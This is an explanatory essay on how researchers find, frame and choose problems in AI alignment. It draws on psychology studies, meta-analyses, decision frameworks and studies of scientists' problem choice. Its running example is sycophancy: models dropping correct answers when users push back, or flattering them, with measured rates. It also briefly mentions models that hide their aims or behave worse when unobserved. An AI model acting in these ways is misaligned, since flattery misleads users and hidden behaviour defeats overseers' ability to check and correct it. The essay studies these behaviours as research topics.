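# Finding, framing and choosing research problems in AI alignment

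## What does it mean to find, formulate and choose a research problem?

Before researchers can solve a problem, someone has to notice it (problem finding), state it as a question that an experiment or an argument could answer (problem formulation), and decide that it deserves months of work (problem choice). Psychologists have studied finding and formulation since the 1960s, and people who study science have looked at how scientists choose among topics. All three matter a good deal in AI alignment, a young field in which few questions have an agreed formulation.

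Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which maps the wider field of AI safety, lists "Defining the system's purpose" as a research area. In most branches of engineering, the customer would define that purpose. Many alignment questions also concern future systems. A researcher who worries that a later model will hide its aims cannot test that model, and has to decide which current model and which of its behaviours to study instead. Researchers also have no agreed measure of success. Developers use benchmarks, standard tests that give a model a score, but Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and documented technical, epistemic and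 sociotechnical shortcomings. A higher score need not mean a safer model, so trying to raise the score is a poor substitute for a research question.

### The steps before solving

Problem finding means noticing or creating a problem that nobody has assigned. Problem formulation means turning a vague worry or puzzle into a question with defined terms, stated assumptions and a test of what would count as an answer. Problem choice means deciding which of several formulated problems to work on. Problem solving means searching for an answer to the chosen question.

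The difficulty of finding a problem is a poor guide to the difficulty of solving it. Jean Pretz, Adam Naples and Robert Sternberg give an example from psychology in the opening chapter of Davidson and Sternberg's *The Psychology of Problem Solving* (2003). Much early psychological research used only male participants, and for a long time nobody asked whether the results held for women. Once a researcher had asked, the obvious next step was to run the same experiments with women. A famous conjecture in mathematics, by contrast, is easy to find because any student can copy it out of a textbook, but proving it may take a century.

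Formulating a problem is a separate step from finding it, as the same chapter shows with a parking shortage. A person who works downtown notices that there is nowhere to park. They might describe the problem as a lack of spaces, which suggests building a garage, or as too many cars sitting idle all day, which suggests carpools or a daytime taxi service that uses the idle cars. The wording of the question determines which solutions people think of. Pretz and colleagues divide a person's mental representation of a problem into an initial state, a goal state, a set of permitted moves and a set of constraints. A usable research question has to specify the same four things: what researchers know now, what would count as an answer, which methods they may use and what limits they work under.

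The steps have no fixed order. A new way of picturing the problem may lead someone to change the goal, and a solution often leads to another problem, as when the members of the carpool discover that they finish work at different times.

Terminology varies in the psychological literature. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis*, a dissertation on how problem finding relates to creativity, counted 13 terms for the process across 199 works. About half of the works used "problem finding", while researchers in mathematics education preferred "problem posing". Some authors switched between terms within one paper. *Problem Finding and Problem Invention* defines problem finding as picking out the most important and tractable problems among many, which is problem choice in the terms used above.

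### Presented and discovered problems

The best-known distinction in this literature is between presented and discovered problems. It comes from Jacob Getzels, a psychologist who helped run the study of art students that Sawyer retells in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Getzels drew the distinction in the 1960s and used it again in a short 1979 paper, "Problem Finding: A Theoretical Note". In the wording that Abdulla quotes from an earlier Getzels paper, a presented problem has a known formulation, a known method of solution and a known solution. A discovered problem has none of these yet. School exercises are presented problems, and so is a request to reproduce an experiment whose result has been published.

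Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024) recall in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* that Getzels wrote a 1979 note to draw attention to the neglect of problem finding in cognitive science. In the note, Getzels also argued that a good solution depends on a good problem, and that finding the problem may be as much of an intellectual achievement as solving it. Problem finding continued to be neglected. Abdulla searched psychology and education databases for titles published between 1950 and 2015 and found "problem solving" 16,848 times and "problem finding" 125 times.

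Most real problems sit somewhere between the two poles. In 1982 Getzels listed ten types of problem situation. They differ in whether the problem has already been posed, exists but has not been identified, or has to be invented, and in whether the solver or anyone else knows a method for solving it. In one type, everyone can see the problem but nobody knows how to approach it, and much alignment work looks like this. The classification also depends on the person, since a supervisor may discover a problem and then present it to a student.

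Researchers can discover a problem without starting from data. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish empirical problems, where a theory conflicts with observations, from theoretical problems, where it conflicts with other things researchers already accept. Their running example is a theory of a mental ability that fits the experiments but would require more computation than any brain could perform. Researchers can see that something is wrong with this theory without running a new experiment. Worries about AI systems that do not yet exist have to begin in much the same way, because there is no system to observe.

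### One complaint, from grumble to research question

Suppose users complain that an AI assistant is too agreeable. The complaint might sit in a feedback log for months as a matter of tone. It becomes a research problem when somebody suspects that the agreeableness makes the assistant less truthful. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The problem is still ill-structured, meaning that nobody has yet fixed its goal, the permitted methods or the test of success.

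One formulation is "How often does the model abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees?" The question implies a way to answer it. A researcher could ask the model 200 exam questions with known answers and, after each correct answer, tell it that it is wrong. If the model gets 150 right and then abandons 30 of those answers, the rate is 30/150, or 20%.

Researchers have measured rates of this kind many times. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were reordered, which removes many lucky guesses. When the simulated user pushed back without offering any content, the rates for three small open models were 0.8% (Gemma-2-9B-it), 10.7% (Mistral-7B-Instruct) and 38.6% (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Earlier studies, summarised in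 *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), found that the bare question "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a correct answer on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. Turning a complaint about tone into a number lets developers compare models and check whether an attempted fix worked.

The abandoned-answer rate leaves out some forms of sycophancy. It doesn't count flattery on matters of opinion, such as whether a poem is good or a business plan is wise, because those questions have no answer key. It also misses praise when there is a key, since a model can flatter the user and still answer correctly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) includes an example in which a user asks for 18 − 12 and the model calls this "a truly insightful question" before correctly answering 6.

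Some of the losses are harder to see. A model that never changes its answer scores a perfect zero, but a useful assistant should reconsider the 50 questions it got wrong in the example above. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out that most studies count only the correct answers a model abandons. It also measures how often pushback leads a model to correct a mistake, and finds that the trade-off between the two depends on how much the model may write before it answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models change their answers more readily when the original answer was wrong, so counting only correct answers misses the cases where the behaviour is most common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* explains that the rate of abandoned correct answers also combines how much weight a model gives to the user with how confident it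 was in its answer. A developer could therefore lower this rate by making the model more confident in its facts without making it less deferential.

Other formulations make other trades. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) has a grader score each reply from −10, for disputing the user's premise, to +10, for adopting it. Matters of opinion now count. But the scale has no place for whether the premise is true, so a reply that agrees with a correct user can look sycophantic. For someone who worries about false answers, the abandoned-answer rate is the better place to start. For someone who worries that flattery nudges people into bad decisions, it mostly measures the wrong thing. (A question can also be precise and still ill-posed, with no single stable answer, which is a separate fault.)

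### Weighing it against other projects

With the question stated, a researcher still has to decide whether to work on it. A common aid is to compare projects on three factors. Importance is how much solving the problem would matter, tractability is how much progress extra effort buys, and neglectedness is how few others are working on it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, traces the framework to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 for the grant-making project that became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors exact definitions, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted:

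- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

In the product, "% of the problem solved" appears once above the line and once below, and so does "% increase in resources". Both cancel:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

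That is the quantity a researcher wants, namely the good that one more person would do by joining.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fully solving the agreeable-assistant problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, and that 50 people already work on it. The rival project is to detect whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching. Solving that would be worth 3,000 units and only 10 people work on it, but progress is five times harder to make.

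| | Agreeable assistant | Unwatched behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: good per 1% solved | 10 | 30 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra person | 2 | 10 |
| Product: good per extra person | 10 | 30 |

The rival problem scores three times higher, even though it is much harder. But this result depends on its tractability estimate, and few people could estimate the tractability of an unsolved problem to within a factor of five. If the rival's tractability is 0.02 instead of 0.1, its product falls to 6 and the agreeable assistant scores higher.

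The formula is true by definition, so its results are only as informative as the estimates people put into it. Those estimates require a common scale for "good done" across projects that prevent quite different harms. The formula also doesn't work for problems that nobody works on yet, such as newly discovered ones, because going from zero people to one is not a finite percentage increase.

### Research taste

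Researchers often make such judgements without writing down numbers. They call this skill research taste, meaning the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, defines it more loosely as an intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry.

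The phrase "research taste" has become popular in studies of AI systems, but the studies measure different things. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, include choosing problems in their definition of taste but set out to test only the experimental part. They give the model a fixed problem and measure how much computing time its experiments need to match an expert's score. A model that needs half the time is scored as having twice the taste. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write research proposals from literature that stopped at the end of 2025, then checked how closely the proposals resembled what human researchers published in 2026. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, test whether a model prefers the same AI safety proposals as experienced safety researchers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) relies on citations. *TastyBench* uses the speed at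 which a paper gathers citations, but describes this as a probably flawed proxy.

Models can score above or below humans depending on which research skill is measured. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn reported that the best model had 2.3 times the experimental taste of their expert baseline. A month later Zhong and colleagues reported that models reached about 18% of the human level in matching the ideas a research community went on to pursue. Both results can be true, since designing efficient experiments on an assigned problem is a different skill from anticipating which ideas a field will take up, and both differ from picking the problem that matters most.

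## Are people who find problems well more creative, and can the skill be taught?

Psychologists have tested the link between problem finding and creativity in dozens of studies. On average, people who score well on problem finding also score slightly higher on creativity. The results vary enormously between studies, though, and few participants were professional researchers. The best-known evidence comes from art students.

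### The art students

In a 1971 paper reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels described their study of 31 men in their third or fourth year at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. One at a time, the students entered a studio with two tables, one of which held 27 objects, including a small human figure, an antique book, a bunch of grapes, a gear shift and a velvet hat. Each student arranged whichever objects he liked on the other table and drew until he thought the drawing was finished. He had no time limit, although in Sawyer's retelling he had one hour. An observer took notes and photographs.

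Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi needed a way to score problem finding from students' behaviour. They reasoned that a student still looking for his subject would consider many objects, pick unusual ones or explore familiar ones closely. Before the drawing began, they counted the objects he touched and scored how rarely other students chose the ones he picked. They also graded how he examined the objects, giving 1 for carrying them straight across, 2 for feeling their weight or holding them up to the eyes, and 3 for experimenting with them, for instance by folding the hat into a new shape. A student who did both of the last two scored 5. During the drawing, they recorded how late the final composition appeared in the photographs, whether the student changed materials or rearranged the objects, and how far he departed from the arrangement on the table.

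Five well-known artists and critics then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had made them. The judges agreed poorly. On originality, which one judge equated with "honesty", the agreement between individual judges was .31, where 1 would be perfect, although the combined score of all five was more reliable, at .69.

The table shows how strongly each behaviour correlated with the ratings. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two scores have no linear relation.

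| Behaviour | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drawing: number of objects touched | .52 | .48 | .16 |
| Before drawing: rarity of the chosen objects | .42 | .35 | .22 |
| Before drawing: close examination of objects | .58 | .44 | .34 |
| While drawing: late appearance of the final composition | .08 | .09 | −.18 |
| While drawing: changing materials or rearranging objects | .37 | .22 | .01 |
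| While drawing: departures from the arrangement | .61 | .44 | .37 |

A combined score for the three behaviours before drawing correlated at .54 with originality. That estimate is imprecise because there were only 31 students, and Abdulla gives a 95% interval of .23 to .75. The correlation with craftsmanship was .28, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group this small.

The rows for touching and examining objects are the best evidence for the claim, because neither behaviour leaves a direct trace in the drawing. But both rows depend on an observer's notes, which nobody checked. The score for departures partly measures the same thing as the score for originality, because a student who drew things that weren't on the table scored high for departures, and a judge could easily call his drawing original for the same reason. Rarity has a similar fault, because a drawing of an object that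 few others chose will stand out. The paper also doesn't adjust for how long each student worked, and a keener student might both handle more objects and draw a better picture.

The row on late composition contradicts a popular lesson from the study. In his 2014 introduction, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that drawings which took shape late earned higher ratings than drawings recognisable from the first strokes. The closest measure of this in the 1971 paper had almost no correlation with originality or overall value. The study therefore supports looking around before starting to draw, but offers little support for leaving the composition open after that.

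### What became of them

Accounts of the follow-ups differ partly because they cover different groups. The 31 men who made drawings belonged to a larger study of 281 students, most of whom completed only questionnaires and tests. According to Sawyer, the researchers traced 27 of these 31 men five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, dealers and sales. The men who had worked in a problem-finding style were far more successful. Of the 11 who had shown the least problem finding, eight had left art. Sawyer doesn't say how many of the others dropped out, so it is hard to judge how large the contrast is.

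The mid-career follow-up drew on the larger group of 281 students and reached 64 of them, or 23%. Csikszentmihalyi dates it to 18 years after graduation in one chapter and to 20 years after the original tests in another. By then some of the most promising students were selling real estate or remodelling houses, and one was a plumbing contractor. The few successful artists stood out for being sociable, practical and career-driven. The most successful of them tailored his paintings to what galleries could sell.

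At art school, the women outscored the men on creativity tests, and their teachers rated them more promising. Eighteen years later, none of the women was professionally known, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that nobody could explain creative success by studying individuals alone, because critics, dealers and other gatekeepers decide what counts as creative. The drawing study included only men, so this difference can't explain its five-year result. But gallery shows and sales are a poor measure of how good an artist's ideas are, and the same caution applies to citations and jobs in research.

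### The average across 40 studies

Other researchers repeated the drawing study with mixed results. Moore adapted the procedure for middle-school writers in *The Relationship between Problem-Finding and Originality, Craftsmanship and Aesthetic Value* (1982) and found a strong link between problem finding and originality, but in only 16 pupils. Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and obtained correlations that Abdulla lists as −.45, −.17, .15 and .65.

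Abdulla pooled 196 correlations between problem finding and creativity from 40 studies with 6,649 participants, an analysis he later published with Sue Hyeon Paek, Bonnie Cramond and Mark Runco. The average was r = .22, with a 95% interval of .11 to .32. Squaring the average gives the share of variance the two scores have in common, about 5%. If both scores follow a bell curve, the better problem finder of two randomly chosen people will also be the more creative one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

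The interval describes only the average correlation. Individual correlations ranged from −.50 to .99, and Abdulla estimated that almost 99% of the variation between results was not due to chance in sampling. The .99 correlation came from a 1978 study by Norman Frederiksen and William Ward with 2,636 participants, about 40% of all participants. A correlation that high is hard to believe, since few psychological tests correlate that well even with themselves. Without it, the average falls to .196.

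Even the interval around the average is probably too narrow. The analysis treats the 196 correlations as separate pieces of evidence, but 40 of them came from a single 1996 study by Michael Mumford and colleagues. Abdulla also found a lopsided pattern of results that appears when small studies with weak findings stay unpublished, though real differences between studies can produce the same pattern. Measurement error would instead lower the observed correlation. If both tests had a reliability of .70, a true correlation of .31 would show up as .22, but even a correlation of .31 means only about 10% shared variance.

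Three features of the studies helped to explain the spread:

- **Age:** the average was .30 for children, .11 for adolescents and .21 for adults.
- **Subject:** it was .36 in writing, .20 in art, .16 in science and mathematics, and .09 in social topics.
- **Scoring:** many studies measured creativity as divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open prompt. The average was .31 when they counted answers, .29 when they scored originality and .15 when they counted the kinds of answer.

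The participants' sex made no significant difference. Nor did the researchers' choice of term, such as "problem finding" or "problem posing".

### Many questions or good ones?

Much of the disagreement probably comes from researchers counting different tasks as problem finding. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi watched people handle objects, while others asked people to invent a puzzle, propose hypotheses or list all the problems they might have with their friends. These tasks probably don't all measure the same ability.

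In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* (2021), Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues gave 90 sixth-graders two kinds of verbal task. In one, the children listed as many problems as they could think of from home, school and other parts of life. In the other, they listed uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush. The number of problems a child listed correlated .70 with the number of uses. It correlated only .14 with the number of ideas in a third task, in which the children said what abstract shapes might represent. A plausible explanation is that children who write long lists in one verbal task also write them in another, because they have a larger vocabulary or try harder.

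The number of problems someone finds may also be a poor guide to how good those problems are. In a 1980 study of 84 undergraduates by Nancy Artley and colleagues, which Abdulla summarises, creativity had a correlation of .47 with the number of questions a student asked and −.07 with their quality. However, Patricia Arlin, who devised the quality score, had found small positive correlations between it and some parts of divergent thinking in 60 women. A test that rewards long lists doesn't measure whether a researcher can find one question worth a year of work.

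### Evidence from science

For science and mathematics, Abdulla found an average correlation of .16, with a 95% interval of .11 to .22. The individual studies vary here too. In 1974 Frederiksen and Franklin Evans gave 395 people five tests of formulating hypotheses. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues report that scores on these tests correlated at .05 to .34 with the number of ideas the same people produced on a divergent-thinking test. In 1990 Steven Hoover and John Feldhusen found correlations of −.11 to .15. In 1994 Hoover tested 40 gifted fifth-graders and found correlations of .34 with the number of ideas and .41 with their variety.

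All of these studies compare one test with another. *Problem finding, problem solving, and cognitive controls* (Rostan, 1994) came closer to professional work by testing 80 men in art and science, some critically acclaimed and others merely competent. The acclaimed men devoted a larger share of their time and exploratory behaviour to finding the problem. Rostan tested them after they had become successful, so it is unclear whether exploring helped them succeed or success gave them the confidence to explore.

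Researchers also dispute whether problem finding is a separate ability. Herbert Simon, who worked on computer models of thought, argued that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving. His evidence included BACON, a program that rediscovered known scientific laws from data. Csikszentmihalyi replied in 1988 that BACON's programmers had chosen data they already knew to contain a regularity, and so had done the problem finding themselves. He also observed that many brilliant students reach graduate school after 17 years of solving assigned problems, but few of them ever identify an important new one.

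The objection to BACON is good, but it doesn't settle whether people use a different ability to choose the data. Csikszentmihalyi himself called the hard evidence "still rather scant". In Abdulla's later analysis, the average correlation between problem finding and creative problem solving was .20, which is consistent with either two distinct skills or one skill that the tests measure badly.

### Can people learn it?

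Mumford, Roni Reiter-Palmon and their colleagues studied problem formulation, which they call problem construction. Abdulla describes two of their tasks. In 1993 Mumford's group had 250 undergraduates work through part of a standard reasoning test and then invent a new item for it. Motivation and a tendency to start things unprompted helped explain the quality and originality of the new items. In 1998 Reiter-Palmon's group showed 194 undergraduates a situation and asked them to restate the problem in as many ways as they could. Those who did this well were better at framing an ambiguous problem in a way they could relate to.

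Problem construction predicted creativity only weakly in this work. The 1998 study contributed a correlation of .20 to Abdulla's analysis, and the 40 correlations from Mumford's 1996 study lie between −.20 and .24. Correlations also can't show whether restating a problem improves the solution, because able students may do both well. To find out, an experimenter has to assign some people at random to restate the problem while others start solving it right away.

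Studies of creativity training come closer to this, although their programmes usually teach much more than problem finding. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) pooled 844 effect sizes from 169 studies. A typical study compared a trained group with an untrained one on a creativity test after the course. On average, the trained groups scored 0.53 standard deviations higher, which would put the typical trained person ahead of about 70% of the untrained group.

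Even though Sio and Lortie-Forgues had tracked down 48 unpublished studies, they found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of studies with favourable results to be published more often than others. Several methods of correcting for the bias all reduced trained people's advantage, to between 0.29 and 0.32 standard deviations, which would put the typical trained person ahead of about 62% of the untrained group.

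That would still be a respectable effect for an educational programme. But many of the studies had weak designs, which probably inflated the average further, and the designs had improved little over five decades. Small classroom studies give noisy results, and those that find no effect are hard to publish. Some developers also test courses they sell, so they have a financial reason not to report failures.

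The gains may not extend far beyond the tests, either. A 2004 meta-analysis by Ginamarie Scott and colleagues, which Sio and Lortie-Forgues review, found larger gains in divergent thinking and creative problem solving than in creative products. A course that has students list unusual uses for objects may mostly prepare them for a test of the same task.

Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that problem finding is the part of training that works best. But a course that teaches problem finding might also last longer, enrol older students or use a weaker test, and any of these could explain better results. Sio and Lortie-Forgues criticise Scott's group for examining more than 40 features of the studies without estimating the effect of one while holding the others constant. The separate effect of problem finding will remain unknown until someone compares courses that differ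 only in whether they teach it.

### From a still life to a research agenda

The obvious objection to applying the drawing study to science is that the set-up was artificial. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi can partly answer it, because 23 of the 31 students said the conditions differed little or not at all from how they usually worked. Artists don't normally handle a tableful of objects before deciding what to paint, but the researchers assumed that artists weigh up feelings and impressions in much the same way, and that handling the objects made this process visible.

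That reply covers artists, who can pick up a velvet hat in a second, whereas a researcher may need weeks to try out a question. Originality can be enough to make a drawing succeed, but an unusual research question may have a false premise or an answer that changes nothing. In their 1971 paper, Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels expected problem finding to lead to success in art only where people reward originality, which they thought people had seen as a hindrance for much of history.

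The link between problem finding and creativity might be stronger among people in general than among the art students, who were an unusually uniform group. All of them had lasted at least three years at a highly competitive school, and correlations tend to shrink when everyone in a sample is already good. The same would apply to a study of working researchers, so a weak correlation there wouldn't prove that problem finding is unimportant to research.

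The two authors left the question open for science and suggested measuring exploration separately in each field. A study in alignment could record how many candidate questions researchers examine before committing to one, and how closely they examine each. Experts who haven't seen these records could then judge the finished work for importance and originality. Keen or able researchers may explore more anyway, so the study would also need to randomly assign some people to spend extra time exploring.

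For now, a researcher has modest grounds for looking closely at several possible questions before choosing one. The evidence is less useful to a mentor choosing between applicants, because a general test of problem finding, with a correlation of .22, would often pick the wrong person. A test made for alignment applicants would therefore need to be validated separately.

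## How do working scientists choose their problems, and which choices pay off?

Most scientists work on problems close to what they and their colleagues already know. Bolder projects earn more citations and prizes when they succeed, but failed projects are seldom published, so nobody knows how often the bold ones fail. This missing data weakens much of the evidence from scientists' careers, including advice from famous scientists.

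### What eminent scientists told interviewers

For *Scientific Elite*, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. She and Jonathan Cole later used interviews to compare how eminent and "rank-and-file" scientists chose their problems. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (Horlings and Gurney, 2012) summarises the answers. Scientists considered how important a problem was, how their peers would respond to a solution, how hard it would be to solve, how long results would take, and whether others were working on it. Established scientists generally thought it a waste of time to work on a problem that others were actively pursuing. They made exceptions for very significant problems that they expected to solve first, and the eminent scientists were more willing than the others to compete on these.

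These criteria resemble importance, tractability and neglectedness, except that a scientist who asks how peers will react is partly estimating the reputation a solution would bring. Solving a problem can earn a scientist a high reputation even if the problem matters little to anyone outside the field.

Scientists' stated reasons for choosing a problem may also differ from their actual reasons. Horlings and Gurney traced the publications of 43 physicists. As doctoral students, the physicists worked in one area, often unconnected to their later research. As postdocs they tried several areas and abandoned those that yielded little, and as professors they settled into a more stable set of areas. But the publication records did not show whether the prospect of reputation led them to take up or drop a topic.

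Scientists sometimes overlook a good problem for years. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, call a discovery "postmature" if it came later than it could have. Their example is sex in bacteria, which Lederberg discovered with Edward Tatum in 1946. The necessary methods had existed for some time, but most biologists assumed that bacteria reproduced only by dividing, so few thought to look.

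### Inside the laboratory

For *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing four molecular biology laboratories at a major US university, all run by scientists with international reputations. He taped their weekly meetings, interviewed the presenters before and after, and followed 19 projects. He relied on the meetings because the scientists often couldn't remember afterwards the steps that had led them to an idea.

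Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker examined four meetings in one laboratory, where scientists reported on 70 experimental conditions. The scientists had predicted the result for 40 of these, and 18 of the predictions (45%) were wrong. They had made no prediction for the other 30. A student newspaper article, The Varsity's *learning from our mistakes* (2010), puts the share of unexpected findings at over half, which is higher than in this sample. The rate in other laboratories could well be lower, because Dunbar chose this one for having plenty of both expected and unexpected findings.

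The group discussed surprises far more than expected findings. Dunbar counted 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected findings and 23 about the 22 expected ones, or roughly ten per surprise and one per expected finding. Twelve of the 18 surprises led someone to propose a new hypothesis, including eight of the ten that contradicted the scientist's existing one. Scientists ignored some surprises, mainly those that came early in a project and concerned only a working assumption needed to run the experiment. Late in a project, they followed up surprises about both working assumptions and hypotheses.

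Scientists therefore do much of their problem finding after a project has begun, with help from colleagues. At one meeting in an HIV laboratory, a postdoc drew 11 conclusions from his data, and the others narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them. Dunbar found 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Only two came from outside biology, and the speakers used both to explain something. When scientists wanted a new hypothesis, they tended to draw an analogy to another organism.

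Dunbar didn't record any ordinary laboratories, so his tapes can't show that attention to surprises made these groups successful. Other researchers have found more variety in how scientists respond to surprises. In a review of this work, Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite Chinn and Brewer's suggestion that responses to an anomaly range from changing the theory to ignoring the anomaly.

### How often chemists take risks

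Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied choices across a whole field by mapping biomedical chemistry from about 6.5 million abstracts (*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a 2013 preprint of their 2015 article). Each point on the map is a chemical, and two chemicals are linked if they appear in the same article. Foster and colleagues then examined what each article from 1983 to 2008 added to the previous year's map.

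| Strategy | What the researchers did | Share of published links | Average citations in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Studied a pair of chemicals that earlier articles had linked | 85.8% | 8.38 |
| New | Linked two known chemicals for the first time | 12.4% | 11.00 |
| Jump | Brought in a chemical that was not yet on the map | 1.8% | 12.90 |

The citation column is for whole articles, so an article with at least one new chemical counts as a jump. Foster and colleagues also divided repeat and new links by whether they join chemicals in the same cluster (a "consolidation") or in different clusters (a "bridge"). A cluster roughly corresponds to a subfield.

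The shares barely changed over 25 years, even though the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Many of the possible links would be chemically impossible or pointless, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists were still passing up good opportunities. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) found a similar preference for familiar subjects in three decades of research on yeast, although yeast biologists had also tended to reach the important subjects first.

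Whether taking the risk leads to more citations on average depends on how often each kind of project fails. A scientist who wanted only to maximise citations would compare the kinds by multiplying each one's chance of publication by its average number of citations. On this measure, new projects match repeats if their chance of publication is 76% (8.38 ÷ 11.00) of the chance for repeats, and jumps match repeats at 65% (8.38 ÷ 12.90). If 80% of repeats led to a publication, new projects would need to lead to one about 61% of the time and jumps about 52%.

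Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects do this well, and concluded that repeating is very probably the better bet for citations. They may be right, but this judgement depends on failure rates, which they could not measure because their data contain only published work. Their finding that risky articles earn more citations on average is much better supported. The method still has a weakness, because two chemicals may appear in one abstract even if the researchers did not study any relationship between them.

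Prizes might explain why some scientists choose risky problems. Foster and colleagues gathered 241,176 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry. The winners had more often introduced new chemicals and made new links between chemicals in the same cluster than other scientists had. The differences were small in absolute terms but large relative to how rare such work is. Prize winners may also have had better-funded laboratories that could survive a failure. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the winners took more risks, had more foresight or were just luckier.

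### What would be fastest for science as a whole?

A cautious choice can make sense for one scientist but slow down science as a whole. Andrey Rzhetsky, Jacob Foster, Ian Foster and James Evans tested this in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), using a similar map of chemicals. They treated a chemical as important if it had many known links, and a problem as difficult if it joined chemicals far apart on the map. They used 30 years of papers and patents to estimate how strongly scientists had favoured important chemicals and easy links. Then they simulated discovery on a sample of the map with thousands of alternative preferences to find which uncovered its links most efficiently.

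Scientists built up knowledge around important molecules and became more cautious over time. This strategy worked well when little of the field had been explored. Once much more was known, riskier strategies were much more efficient. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery, because it saves others from repeating them.

The simulation in *Choosing experiments* measures how quickly scientists find links, not how much each link matters, so a strategy could do well by finding thousands of trivial ones. The paper is therefore better evidence that a mature field can become too cautious than a guide to which risks are worth taking. A field also doesn't need every scientist to be bold. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* simulates scientists searching for the true statistical model of some data. Populations dominated by "mavericks", who can move freely between very different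 models, found the true model fastest, but an even mix of research styles had enough mavericks to get the same benefit.

In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue that scientists avoid these risks because the scientific community can see their results but can't easily see how hard they worked or how risky their projects were. A failed project could reflect either a risky attempt or a lack of effort. Rewarding only results leads researchers to work hard on safe projects, while rewarding them regardless of results leads some to stop trying. Funders add to the pressure to choose safe projects because they judge proposals before the work is done and prefer those likely to succeed. Bergstrom told the science writer George Musser that researchers and funding agencies blame each other for the lack of risky work (*Risky Business*, 2026).

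Tenure offers a partial test of whether security encourages risk, since it protects a professor's job after a failure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that after US academics received tenure, they moved to more novel work and a smaller share of their papers became hits. This is consistent with security encouraging risk, but people could also change direction as they age, and the study had no comparison group of researchers who were refused tenure.

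### The cost of changing fields

Ryan Hill and colleagues measured another risk, that of moving away from one's earlier work, in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its authors had cited before. The less the two overlapped, the larger the "pivot". Their data covered about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. Just over 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited, compared with about 2% of those furthest away. The penalty grew steadily with distance and has worsened over the decades.

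Scientists seem to face a penalty for changing fields even when their old research was going well. The COVID-19 pandemic gave many successful scientists a sudden reason to switch, and Musser reports that they faced the same penalty. Lack of reputation doesn't seem to explain it, since younger and older scientists were affected about equally. Hill and colleagues found that scientists who made large pivots drew less on the new field's established combinations of knowledge, which suggests that they hadn't yet learned what their readers took for granted.

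*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline as early as admission to doctoral programmes, before applicants have much of a reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely than others to produce exceptional work. The last result counts against the usual defence of changing fields, which is that a few outsiders will do something remarkable.

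There is still some case for pivoting. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), objected that the analysis underexplored the benefits of pivoting and the timing of rewards. A physicist whose first biology paper is poor may still write an excellent fifth. For someone moving into alignment from another field, the closest comparison is probably the pandemic, which also drew people from many disciplines to an urgent problem. The practical lesson is to find a collaborator who knows the new field and not to judge the move by the first paper.

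### Exploring before a hot streak

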